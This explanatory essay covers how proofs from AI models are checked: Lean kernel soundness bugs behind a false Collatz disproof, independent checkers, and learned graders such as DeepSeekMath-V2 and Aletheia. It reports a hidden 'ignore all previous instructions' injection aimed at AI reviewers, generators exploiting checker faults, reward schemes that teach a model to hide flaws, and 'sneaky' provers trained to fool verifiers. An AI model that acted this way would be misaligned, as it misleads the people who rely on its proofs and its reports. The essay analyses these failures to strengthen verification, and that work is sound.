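The ten results that OpenAI published on 1 August 2026 came with challenge files. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the results answer problems on which the main result had seen no progress for at least a decade. The accompanying paper is 249 pages long, but a reader who wants to know what the Lean code proves can start with twelve formal statements. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a post by the IT company noze, says the release lists the name and file of each statement and the axioms it uses. The ten main files contain no `sorry`, no added axioms and no `native_decide`.

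A `sorry` count of zero doesn't by itself show that every step was fully verified, although Quartz (2026) drew that conclusion from the zero count it reported for the repository. The theorem `borrowed` contains no `sorry` either, and DeepSeek's faulty proofs contained none that a reader could see in the text. noze did find `sorry` in OpenAI's repository, in the folder of challenge files, where it belongs because a challenge file states a theorem without proving it.

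With these files, anyone can run comparator on the ten proofs, but OpenAI supplied both the challenges and the solutions, so a match shows only that the two agree. Someone outside the company has to read the twelve statements and the definitions they rely on, or write them independently. noze also describes comparator as an independent kernel, which could give a false sense of security, because comparator runs Lean's own kernel and at the time added a second one only if the user asked for it.

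Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, notes that OpenAI did not publish its prompts or say how many other problems it had tried without success. People can check the ten proofs without that information, but it would help them judge how good the generator is.

### A false proof with blue ticks

The bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits published in September 2026 received blue ticks even though the kernel made no mistake. Some functions in Lean's library have two versions, a logical definition that the kernel uses and a faster compiled one. *Type Checking in Lean 4* lists the agreement between these versions among the things users have to trust. Trail of Bits found a text-handling function whose two versions gave different results for an extreme input. Lean could prove one result from the definition, and `native_decide` supplied the other as an axiom, which produced a contradiction.

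Comparator would reject this proof under its usual settings because of the extra axiom. A custom script would have missed the axiom if it searched only for `Lean.trustCompiler`, the old name that the Lean Language Reference still gives as the sign of a compiled calculation, because Lean had generated a different name for this particular theorem. Allowing only the three standard axioms would have caught it.

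An extra axiom of this kind doesn't mean a theorem is false. The AI company Harmonic used `native_decide` in its solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kim Morrison reviewed those uses by hand and found them acceptable, though a little worrying because the compiled code triggered internal errors. Boris Alexeev has also posted proofs that use `native_decide`, and said he hadn't known they did.

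Trail of Bits found the fault while using the AI model GPT-5.6 to test a new way of reviewing code. Lean's developers fixed a related memory problem within about three hours and the disagreement itself within five days. The fault affects every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Each Lean project specifies the version it needs, so older projects keep the fault until someone updates them.

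## Faults in checkers, and the use of several independent ones

Trail of Bits' false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem could be spotted by the unusual axiom in the list of axioms it used. A *soundness bug*, a fault that makes the kernel accept a proof it should reject, may not show up in that list. The axioms look normal, and every tool that relies on the kernel gives the same wrong result. In the summer of 2026, people working with AI models found several soundness bugs in Lean, and one of these bugs helped a false theorem get past two separately written kernels.

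### From one contradiction to every theorem

People usually demonstrate a soundness bug with a proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that by definition has no proof. Anyone who has such a proof can prove any other statement P in one line:

```
theorem anything (P : Prop) (h : False) : P := h.elim
```

Lean is right to accept this theorem, and the same reasoning works in ordinary logic. Suppose someone has proved both A and "not A". From A it follows that "A or P" is true, whatever P is. But A is false, so P must be true. With a proof of `False`, one could therefore both prove and disprove the Riemann hypothesis, each in one line. A bug that allowed only a proof of 0 = 1 would be just as bad, because Lean can prove that 0 and 1 are different, and the two results together give `False`.

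A soundness bug in a kernel invalidates only the accepted proofs that use it. Most of the bugs found in 2026 require such odd input that a mathematician would be very unlikely to trigger them by accident. They matter when the proof comes from a generator that may search for them.

### Searching kernels for faults

*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) states that nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel. For Lean 4, the developers rewrote almost everything except the kernel, to which they added fast arithmetic, nested data types and a built-in way to take a component out of a structure. Some soundness bugs came with these features. The rewrite also made the older independent checkers unusable.

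Carneiro considers three ways to prevent or catch such bugs: testing, writing a second checker independently, and proving a checker correct. He thinks testing helps more with frequent, minor errors. Soundness bugs are rare and tend to occur in cases the developer never thought of, so nobody has written a test for them.

AI models can now look for such cases. In July 2026, Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean's official kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel did not check one kind of declaration for leftover variables, which can act like unproved assumptions. According to the notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026), an attacker could exploit this only with a program running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted, and the bug didn't affect comparator.

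The notes for Lean 4.33.0 and Lean 4.34.0 (2026) together list eight soundness faults that the developers fixed between late July and mid-September, including Hulin's. Six were in the kernel's code, one in the module system, and one in the runtime, which manages memory for Lean programs.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 25 July 2026, three days after the fix for Hulin's bug, Ramana Kumar published Lean code, produced with AI assistance, that seemed to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that the halving and 3n + 1 steps always lead to 1. Kumar's code contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

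Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, later published a postmortem. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post by skybrian on the discussion site Tildes, quotes long passages from it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's code to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug as issue 14576. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. Joachim Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day.

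The bug was in the code for nested data types. Here is a harmless example of one:

```
inductive Tagged (α : Type) (label : Nat) where
  | mk : α → Tagged α label         -- stores an α, but never uses the label

inductive Tree where
  | leaf : Tree
  | node : Tagged Tree 5 → Tree     -- a Tree inside a Tagged
```

A `Tagged` item contains one value of type α. Its type also includes a number, the label, which is called a *phantom parameter* because it doesn't appear in the stored data. `Tree` is nested because a tree can contain a `Tagged` item that contains another tree.

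To check `Tree`, the kernel makes a special copy of `Tagged` for trees and checks that instead. The copy only has to describe the stored data, so it leaves out the label 5, and the kernel never checked the expression in that position. It therefore accepted declarations with an ill-typed expression there, such as a function applied to the wrong kind of input, and an attacker could use such a declaration to derive `False`. The fix makes the kernel check these arguments too.

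To trigger the bug, an attacker needed a program that sent such a declaration straight to the kernel. If the declaration was typed into a Lean file, the elaborator would check the label and report an error.

Nanoda did check this position, but the older version had an unrelated fault in how it checked *projections*. These are Lean expressions such as "the first component of this pair", and they include the name of the type that the component comes from. Nanoda did not verify that name. The false disproof put a projection with a wrong type name in the position that Lean's kernel skipped, and nanoda accepted the projection.

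Jeremy Chen had found nanoda's fault independently, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan reported the one in Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that the discoveries had a common cause, since models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available. Hulin's discovery a few days earlier fits this explanation, though it doesn't settle how Kumar's model came to use nanoda's fault.

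De Moura describes the bug as a mistake in the program, not a flaw in Lean's logic. According to the notes for Lean 4.32.2 (2026), a malicious program could use it to get the kernel to accept any theorem, even if the recipient used comparator. The notes urge people who check untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean. The Lean FRO also promised more tests and more independent checkers.

### How separately written checkers fail together

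Two rare faults seldom coincide by accident, but a generator with information about both can combine them deliberately. The bug in Lean's kernel made this particularly easy because the kernel completely ignored one position. The generator only needed an expression that could go in that position and that nanoda would wrongly accept.

Checkers can also share a fault because one developer copied another's code. Carneiro's own checker, lean4lean, is written in Lean, but its code for data types was ported from the official kernel, so it had the Collatz bug too. Running it as a second check on Kumar's code would not have exposed the bug.

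Developers can also make the same mistake without copying. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find three more routes to a proof of `False`, which the notes for Lean 4.34.0 describe. One involves Lean's rule that any two proofs of the same statement are equal. For example, 0 and 1 each give a proof of "there is a number less than 2", and Lean treats the two proofs as equal. The kernel must therefore never let anyone extract the number from such a proof, since that would make 0 equal to 1. Before allowing this kind of extraction, called a projection, the kernel tests whether the expression is a proof. The test got stuck on some unusual expressions, and the kernel then treated them as non-proofs when it should have rejected them. Nanoda also accepted the resulting proof of `False`.

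Another of Selsam's bugs was in how the kernel stored the results of comparisons. Its test for whether two expressions are equal can miss some equalities. For example, it might confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, but not that A equals C. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal, so it accepted A and C as equal only if it had already found both equal to B. An OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to build two different false proofs, and nanoda rejected both. The kernel now stores each pair separately, so the result of a comparison no longer depends on earlier ones.

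The third route exploited a flaw in Lean's runtime, not its logic. The runtime counts how many parts of a program are using each object in memory and deletes the object when the count reaches zero. Because the counter had a fixed number of digits, an attacker on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory could make it overflow and start again, after which Lean would delete an object that was still in use. With some further work, this too led to a proof of `False`.

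| Fault in the official kernel or its runtime | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped arguments in nested data types (the Collatz case) | Did not have it, but an older version accepted the same file because of another fault | Had it, through ported code |
| Proofs mistaken for ordinary data | Accepted the same false proof | Believed not to have it |
| Equality answers that depended on earlier comparisons | Rejected both false proofs | Not reported |
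| Overflowing memory counter | Unaffected, because it does not use Lean's runtime | Not reported |

De Moura argues for having many kernels because a disagreement between two of them can expose a bug that neither would have caught alone. The table supports him. Nanoda disagreed with the official kernel about the stored comparisons, and the current version of nanoda would have rejected Kumar's file. But this approach only works when kernels disagree, and these two did not disagree about the proofs mistaken for data. In the passages skybrian quotes, de Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false disproof needed two distinct bugs, but that people have to keep both kernels up to date.

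That conclusion seems right. Requiring one more kernel to accept a proof never lets through a false proof that the others would have stopped. The Collatz case shows only that the recipient can't estimate the risk by multiplying two small error rates, because a generator can download every public kernel, test its proof on all of them, and submit it only when they all accept.

The recipient's one lasting advantage is that a stored proof can be checked again. A false proof that passes every kernel today may fail next year on a corrected or new one, but other people may have relied on the theorem by then.

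Checking a proof with extra kernels does not detect a false axiom. Each kernel would accept the axiom in Trail of Bits' proof as given and correctly confirm that the conclusion follows from it.

### The Lean Kernel Arena

The Lean Kernel Arena gives developers of checkers a common set of tests. In February 2026 it covered five checkers. In a message in the Zulip Chat Archive, Breitner called three of them serious and complete: the official kernel, lean4lean and nanoda. By late November there were 36 entries, written in languages that include COBOL, Fortran, x86-64 assembly and TeX, which is normally used to typeset mathematics.

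A checker should reject the 97 tests that are invalid proofs and accept the 150 that are valid. Either answer is acceptable on the other 30, because they are corner cases that have no known exploit and rarely come up in practice. Two good checkers can therefore disagree without either having a soundness bug, so someone has to find out whether a given disagreement comes from one.

A checker may also *decline* a test, for instance because it doesn't support some feature. The Arena counts crashes and timeouts as declined too. Declining is safe, since the proof doesn't get accepted, but a checker that declined everything would never make a mistake and would be useless. The Arena therefore ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid ones they reject, then by their speed on Mathlib, and only then by how many tests they decline. These are some of the results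 from Lean Kernel Arena in late November 2026:

| Checker | Invalid: rejected | Invalid: declined | Invalid: wrongly accepted | Valid: accepted | Valid: declined | Valid: wrongly rejected | Processor time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | 97 | 0 | 0 | 150 | 0 | 0 | 33.7 min |
| nano-lean | 97 | 0 | 0 | 150 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 min |
| nanoda | 97 | 0 | 0 | 148 | 2 | 0 | 16.0 min |
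| lean4lean | 97 | 0 | 0 | 143 | 0 | 7 | 40.3 min |
| con-leche | 94 | 3 | 0 | 144 | 6 | 0 | 17.0 min |
| con-ron | 94 | 3 | 0 | 144 | 6 | 0 | 9.6 min |
| evmlean | 86 | 11 | 0 | 106 | 44 | 0 | not completed |
| vow-lean-kernel | 84 | 11 | 2 | 116 | 33 | 1 | not completed |

Of the 36 entries, 27 accepted no invalid proof, and the other nine accepted between one and six each. A second check can be quick. Nano-lean needs about a minute for all of Mathlib, and even lean4lean takes only a fifth longer than the official kernel. These times are estimates based on the number of instructions the processor carries out.

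Separately written checkers can also share faults. The nine entries made 29 wrong acceptances, but on only 14 of the 97 invalid proofs. Six entries accepted the same invalid proof, which concerns a recursion rule for nested data types. Some of the six are variants of one another, but they include checkers written in Rust, C++, Lean and a new language called Vow. The Collatz bug also involved nested data types, which seem to be hard for checker authors in general.

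The 36 entries include fewer than 36 independent checkers. Several are versions of one program for different platforms, and others probably started as copies of nanoda. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* explicitly describes kiota as written from scratch and "Not a nanoda fork".

A perfect score is good evidence that a checker is free of known faults. The official kernel now rejects all 97 invalid proofs, but a perfect score in early July would not have shown that it had no soundness bugs. The Arena asks people to submit more invalid proofs, and each new bug can become a test for every other checker.

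Developers' own descriptions of their checkers are weaker evidence than test results. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* says that an AI agent using Claude Code wrote the entire kernel. The description calls the kernel "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but it accepted two invalid proofs in the tests.

### Proving that a checker is correct

A proof that a checker is correct can cover cases that no test includes. It starts from an exact description of the logic's rules and shows that the checker accepts a proof only if those rules allow it. For example, one rule in Carneiro's description of Lean covers applying a function f to an input a. Verifying the code that handles function application means showing that whenever the code assigns a type to f(a), the rule gives f(a) that type.

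Carneiro has proved this kind of result for parts of lean4lean. He has also proved some basic facts about the rules, for instance that replacing a variable in a valid expression with anything of the right type gives another valid expression. Through this work, he found a soundness bug in the official kernel, which has since been fixed.

The largest gap Carneiro acknowledges in the theory is in data types. Lean4lean can check them, but he has not yet specified exactly which new rules a data type may add to the logic. The Collatz bug was in the code that checks data types, and lean4lean had it. The bug therefore shows how little protection a partly verified checker gives outside its verified part, but it is not evidence against verification.

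Con-leche, written in Lean, and con-ron, written in Rust, are newer projects that aim at a verified checker for Lean. Both check Mathlib much faster than the official kernel, so a verified checker need not be slow. They decline a few tests that other checkers can handle, which is sensible because the developers of a verified checker have to prove something about every feature it supports. Verifying a Rust program also requires connecting the Rust code to the description of Lean's rules, and users have to trust any step in that connection that hasn't been proved.

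The most complete example is for HOL Light, whose logic is simpler. Candle is a version of HOL Light built on CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. *Verified Proof Checking* explains that the CakeML project's standard covers both the proof system and the checker's code, including its optimisations. Candle's correctness proof extends to the machine code that the processor runs, so users don't have to trust the compiler. They still have to trust the hardware, the proof's mathematical model of it, and HOL4, the proof assistant that checked the proof. They also have to assume that the logic is consistent.

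MetaRocq does similar work for Rocq. It describes Rocq's logic in Rocq and includes a checker for a large part of that logic, with a proof that the checker is correct. The proof assumes that every computation on a well-typed expression in the logic terminates. The developers can't prove this assumption in Rocq, because it would imply that Rocq's logic is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out proving that within Rocq.

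The theorem applies to any consistent system T with explicit rules that is strong enough for ordinary reasoning about whole numbers. The main idea is as follows:

1. Gödel constructed a statement G that amounts to "G has no proof in T". Suppose that T proved G. Checking a proof is a finite calculation, which T can reproduce, so T would also prove that G *has* a proof. This contradicts G. If T is consistent, it therefore can't prove G.
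2. The argument in step 1 is simple enough to carry out in T itself. T thus proves "if T is consistent, then G has no proof", which is the same as "if T is consistent, then G".
3. If T could also prove "T is consistent", it would prove G. But step 1 has shown that a consistent T can't do that.

A proof of this kind would be worthless as evidence anyway. An inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that it is consistent.

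One can prove a system consistent in a stronger system, but the stronger system's consistency is then open to the same question. Carneiro's 2019 consistency proof for Lean relies on set theory with additional large sets. He points out that it no longer applies directly to Lean 4, because nested data types and a new rule about structures change the logic, although later work by Ullrich covers some of the changes. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino prove that a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in Lean's type theory exactly when it has one in this kind of set theory. For such statements, trusting Lean's logic means trusting only that set theory.

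Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out a proof in Lean that a checker accepts only proofs that follow Lean's rules, because that statement doesn't imply that the rules are consistent. Consistency has to be assumed only to conclude further that the checker will never accept a proof of `False`. The faults from the summer of 2026 discussed here were all in programs, not in the rules, so a complete correctness proof could exclude faults of this kind.

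Another, more practical circularity arises when Lean's kernel checks the correctness proof of a Lean checker, because a bug in the kernel could let through a wrong proof. Carneiro mentions that lean4lean can check its own source code, but a faulty checker might approve itself. Independent kernels help here too, because many of them can check the same correctness proof, and an accidental error would have to get past them all. People also have much less reason to suspect a deliberate attack in this proof than in one from an unknown generator.

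## When the checker is itself an AI model

Proof kernels can check only formal proofs, but most mathematics, including much of what AI models produce, is written in ordinary language. To check these informal proofs automatically, developers use a *learned grader*, an AI model that reads a proof and judges whether it is correct. A learned grader can read almost any paper as written and explain what seems wrong.

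An AI checker lacks several of a kernel's guarantees. When it accepts a proof, it has only failed to find an error, and it may find one if it reads the same proof again. People also cannot inspect the model as they can a small kernel.

Text in a paper can also manipulate a learned grader. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a hidden instruction that Nick Brown found in a figure in a preprint. The instruction, to ignore all previous instructions and review the paper favourably, was written in tiny letters the same colour as the graph. An AI model might follow such an instruction, but a kernel could not interpret it.

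### DeepSeekMath-V2: grading the grader

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with three roles. A generator writes proofs in prose. A learned grader, called the *verifier*, lists the faults in a proof and scores it. A *meta-verifier* judges whether those faults are real.

Developers had mostly trained AI models for mathematics by rewarding correct final answers. But a model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, and many theorems have no final answer to check. When grading, models trained this way also often accepted proofs with obvious flaws.

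The DeepSeek team collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs and had a model write candidate solutions. Mathematicians then scored a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap got 0. The verifier trained on these scores with the reward

reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

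and got nothing if its response was in the wrong format. If the expert gave 0.5 and the verifier gave 1, for example, the reward was 0.5.

Under this reward scheme, if a proof deserves 0, the verifier can invent a fault, give the proof 0 and still earn the full reward. A generator that relied on this feedback would then try to repair a correct step. So the mathematicians also scored the verifier's written analyses, and the team used these scores to train the meta-verifier. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score for its analysis, so a correct score with an invented fault no longer earned the full reward.

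On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, whose ratings were also used to train the verifier, so ratings by mathematicians would have been stronger evidence of improvement.

Judging an objection is easier than finding one because it doesn't require searching the whole proof. Suppose the verifier objects that step 4 divides by x − y, which is zero if x = y. The meta-verifier only has to look at step 4 and check whether x can equal y.

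### Rewarding a generator for admitting errors

When Shao and colleagues asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore trained it to assess itself honestly. Its response now had to contain a proof and an analysis with a score, and its reward was

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × agreement × analysis quality

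The verifier supplies the proof score. Agreement is 1 − |generator's own score − verifier's score|, and analysis quality is a meta-verification score. If the analysis quality is 1, the rewards are as follows:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A generator that can't find a proof therefore scores higher if it reports the failure. But the formula rewards agreement with the verifier even when the verifier is wrong. If the verifier rates a flawed proof 1, the generator gets 1.00 if it also rates the proof 1 and only 0.76 if it rates it 0. Training then teaches the generator to hide the flaw, or at least not to look for it.

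The verifier therefore has to improve along with the generator, which requires fresh proofs with reliable scores. In the last two rounds of training, the team produced these scores automatically:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. If an analysis reports a fault, several meta-verifications decide by majority vote whether the fault is real.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive this vote, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a real fault, the proof gets a 1. Otherwise the team discards it or sends it to a mathematician.

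Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgments, but give no error rate. The danger is that if every analysis misses a flaw, the proof gets a 1 and the verifier is then trained on that label.

The roles also became less separate during training. The team started the generator from a copy of the verifier, and in the final experiments a single model both wrote and graded the proofs. This setup gives each task its own training signal, but it doesn't provide the independent errors that make an additional grader valuable.

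### Sixty-four readings of the same proof

For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and analyses each one 64 times. It keeps the 64 proofs with the best average scores and pairs each with eight analyses, preferably ones in which it found faults. It writes a revised proof for each proof-analysis pair. The process stops after 16 rounds or when a proof passes all 64 analyses.

Mathematicians graded the system's best proofs from three competitions. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit for another. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues report that its proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 readings, and that it usually identified the real faults in its other attempts.

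DeepSeekMath-V2 also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school competition. That comparison is much weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs, and only DeepSeek's generator had been trained to score well with that verifier.

How much 64 readings help depends on why a reading misses an error. Suppose each reading has a 10% chance of catching a particular error, independently of the others. The chance that all 64 miss it is 0.9^64, or about 0.1%. If each reading has a 1% chance of catching it, the chance that all 64 miss it is 53%. If the model is prone to the same mistake that caused the error, every reading may miss it.

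Requiring unanimity also leads to rejecting correct proofs. If each reading has a 1% chance of raising a false objection, a correct proof is rejected 47% of the time. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) studies *pessimistic verification*, which likewise rejects a proof if any of several readings reports an error. This rule makes sense when false acceptances are much worse than false rejections, provided that the generator can try again.

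### Comparing graders with experts

Early AI graders performed poorly. In *Proof or Bluff?* (March 2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had people grade AI solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and most of the models scored under 5%. AI models grading the same solutions gave far higher marks and often awarded points for unjustified steps.

Later that year, Luong, Hwang and colleagues at Google DeepMind published IMO-GradingBench as part of *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. It contains 1,000 proofs of olympiad-style problems, graded by human experts. A model is given only the problem and the proof, and must sort the proof into one of four categories from correct to incorrect. The best model tested matched the experts' category only about half the time. Some of the disagreements were between neighbouring categories, so this figure doesn't measure how often the model accepted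 wrong proofs as correct.

The same researchers also built a grader that receives a reference solution and marking guidelines. They compared its average score for each of 14 AI models with the experts' average. The correlation was 0.96 on the easier problems and 0.93 on the harder ones, where 1 would be a perfect linear match.

These results are compatible, because errors can cancel out in an average. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 problems, and a grader rejects ten of the correct proofs but accepts ten of the wrong ones. The grader still counts 50 successes, although 20 of its verdicts are wrong. Such a grader could rank models well but be unreliable on individual proofs. The grader also had a reference solution, which nobody has for an open problem.

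More training data graded by people helps AI models check proofs. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues collected more than 5,000 AI-written proofs that people had graded. A model with eight billion parameters, trained on these proofs, judged proofs about as accurately as Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more capable general model. Again, most of the problems came from competitions.

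### Aletheia and open problems

Google DeepMind's Aletheia applies learned grading to research. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a solution in prose, looks for faults and revises it, repeating this until the solution passes or the agent gives up. Like DeepSeekMath-V2, it uses a language model for all three tasks, in this case Gemini Deep Think. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), Aletheia also searches the web to confirm that the theorems it cites exist, and uses outside software for complicated calculations. These tools catch some errors that rereading can't, such as a misremembered theorem.

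Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open, and used the agent's own grading to narrow the field before mathematicians read the results. The mathematicians reached a verdict on 200 candidate solutions that passed this filter. They found 137 (68.5%) fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős meant to ask, and some of those repeated solutions already in the literature. The team credits Aletheia with solving four open questions autonomously.

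Most of the accepted proofs were therefore wrong, even though the agent had checked them. The 68.5% figure is the share of accepted proofs that were wrong, not the share of wrong proofs that the grader accepts. It may be high largely because correct proofs were rare, as in the earlier calculation of acceptance rates. Experts would need to read the rejected proofs too to work out the grader's false acceptance and false rejection rates.

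A smaller test went better. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten lemmas from their current research. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a majority of assessors accepted Aletheia's proofs of six of the lemmas, and that experts judged about five of an internal OpenAI model's proofs to be correct. Aletheia returned no solution for the other four lemmas. This is very useful, because a generator that returns nothing when it can't find a proof saves its readers a lot of work.

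Even experts had trouble judging these proofs. The assessors disagreed about one of Aletheia's six proofs. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (2026) acknowledges that the team behind the agent ran the evaluation itself, with help from other experts at Google. Scientific American reported that specialists soon questioned several submissions that had at first looked credible. Expert grades are therefore a fallible standard for measuring graders, and they become less reliable as the mathematics gets harder.

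### Training a generator to convince a weaker checker

If a proof is hard to check, one can try to improve the checker or try to get clearer proofs. *Prover–verifier games*, which Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021, do both. In the version that Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tested at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), a large language model writes solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and a much smaller one checks them. Each round works like this:

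1. The small model, the verifier, trains to predict whether a solution is correct. The researchers know the answers, so they can tell it when it is wrong.
2. A "helpful" prover trains to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A "sneaky" prover trains to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
4. The verifier trains again on the new solutions, including the ones that fooled it.

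The sneaky prover exposes the verifier's weaknesses by producing solutions that the researchers know are wrong. The helpful prover can't rely on the same tricks, because it is rewarded only for correct solutions, and the verifier learns to give lower scores to solutions that use them.

Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People working under time pressure also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training progressed, although the prover had trained only to convince a small model. Training for correct answers alone made solutions harder for people to check, but it produced more accurate answers than the game did.

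The people also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions, so a developer who uses this method also creates a model that is good at writing convincing wrong proofs. The results are also hard to extend to research. Grade-school problems have known answers, which made it possible to label solutions as right or wrong when training the verifier. For a new theorem, somebody would already have to know which proofs are wrong, which is what the verifier is meant to determine.

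### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's October 2026 release included both proofs that Lean had checked and proofs written only in prose. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 problems and grouped the resulting manuscripts into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI warned that some results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

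Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting statements. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that an internal audit found the errors.

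The 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this isn't an estimate of the error rate, because some revisions were minor and few people had read many of the papers by then. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 in his own field. He told New Scientist that seven seemed relevant to him and that just one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

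The spread of the sign error also shows a practical difference between prose and Lean. When a lemma in a Lean project turns out to have no proof, the software can list every theorem that depends on it. With prose papers, someone has to work out which other manuscripts used the faulty construction. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, was not surprised that one error affected three papers and told Retraction Watch he expected more. He thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

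In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the majority that Lean has not checked.

24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports that the mathematician Melissa Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an available AI model, about one of the more prominent results in these papers. The model called it a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. The model may have been right or wrong, but without a specific faulty step to examine, Lee had little reason to believe either.

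A Lean proof doesn't fully settle whether the accompanying paper is right, either. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen discuss this in a 2026 preprint on AI-generated mathematics and its translation into Lean. *ProofStudio* (Nagashima, 2026) cites the preprint for discrepancies between prose arguments and their formal versions. Such a discrepancy can arise even if the formal statement is right. Suppose a paper argues that 7 is prime because every odd number greater than 1 is prime. An AI model translating this into Lean will fail to prove the false general claim, but it can easily prove that 7 is prime by trying the possible divisors. Lean then accepts the theorem even though the paper's argument is wrong.

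The theorem still holds in this case, but a reader who learns the method from the paper and applies it to 9 will get a false result. Anyone who relies on the prose argument therefore has to check that the formal proof follows it, or read the prose as carefully as if there were no Lean proof.

### When a learned grader is enough

Learned graders are useful where their mistakes do little harm or are easy to notice, such as when deciding what people should read first. Aletheia's filter let through many wrong proofs, but it left mathematicians with about 200 candidates to judge instead of attempts at 700 problems. However, they will probably never see any correct proofs that the filter rejected.

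An AI checker can also give feedback during a search. If DeepSeek's verifier wrongly flags an error, the generator wastes some computation on an unnecessary revision. If the search ends with a formal check, even accepting a flawed proof does little harm, because the kernel will reject it.

A third use is finding errors for a person to confirm. A sign error in a long calculation can take days to find but a minute to verify once someone points to the line. An objection is therefore much more useful than an approval, because a person can test "The sign in line 12 is wrong" directly but has to reread the whole proof to test "I found no errors". *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) grades proofs step by step, which suits this use because it ties each objection to a place in the text.

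All three uses still leave people with a lot to read. In the experiment behind *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a fresh agent reviewed every result the other agents produced. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked themselves, but estimated that a full review would take them months. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's output.

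A formal check is needed when a learned grader's approval would otherwise be final. This is the case if nobody will read the proof, if many later results will depend on it, or if the generator has trained against the grader and may have learned which errors it misses. A formal check matters most for famous open problems, where almost all proposed proofs are wrong.

Some results are easier to check than that. In August 2026, Levent Alpöge and two colleagues, assisted by Claude, announced a Hadamard matrix of order 668, the smallest order for which nobody had found one. The matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s with 668 rows. Multiplying any two different rows entry by entry and adding the products gives 0. A short program can test all 222,778 pairs of rows, so nobody needs a learned grader or even a formal proof to be confident of the result.

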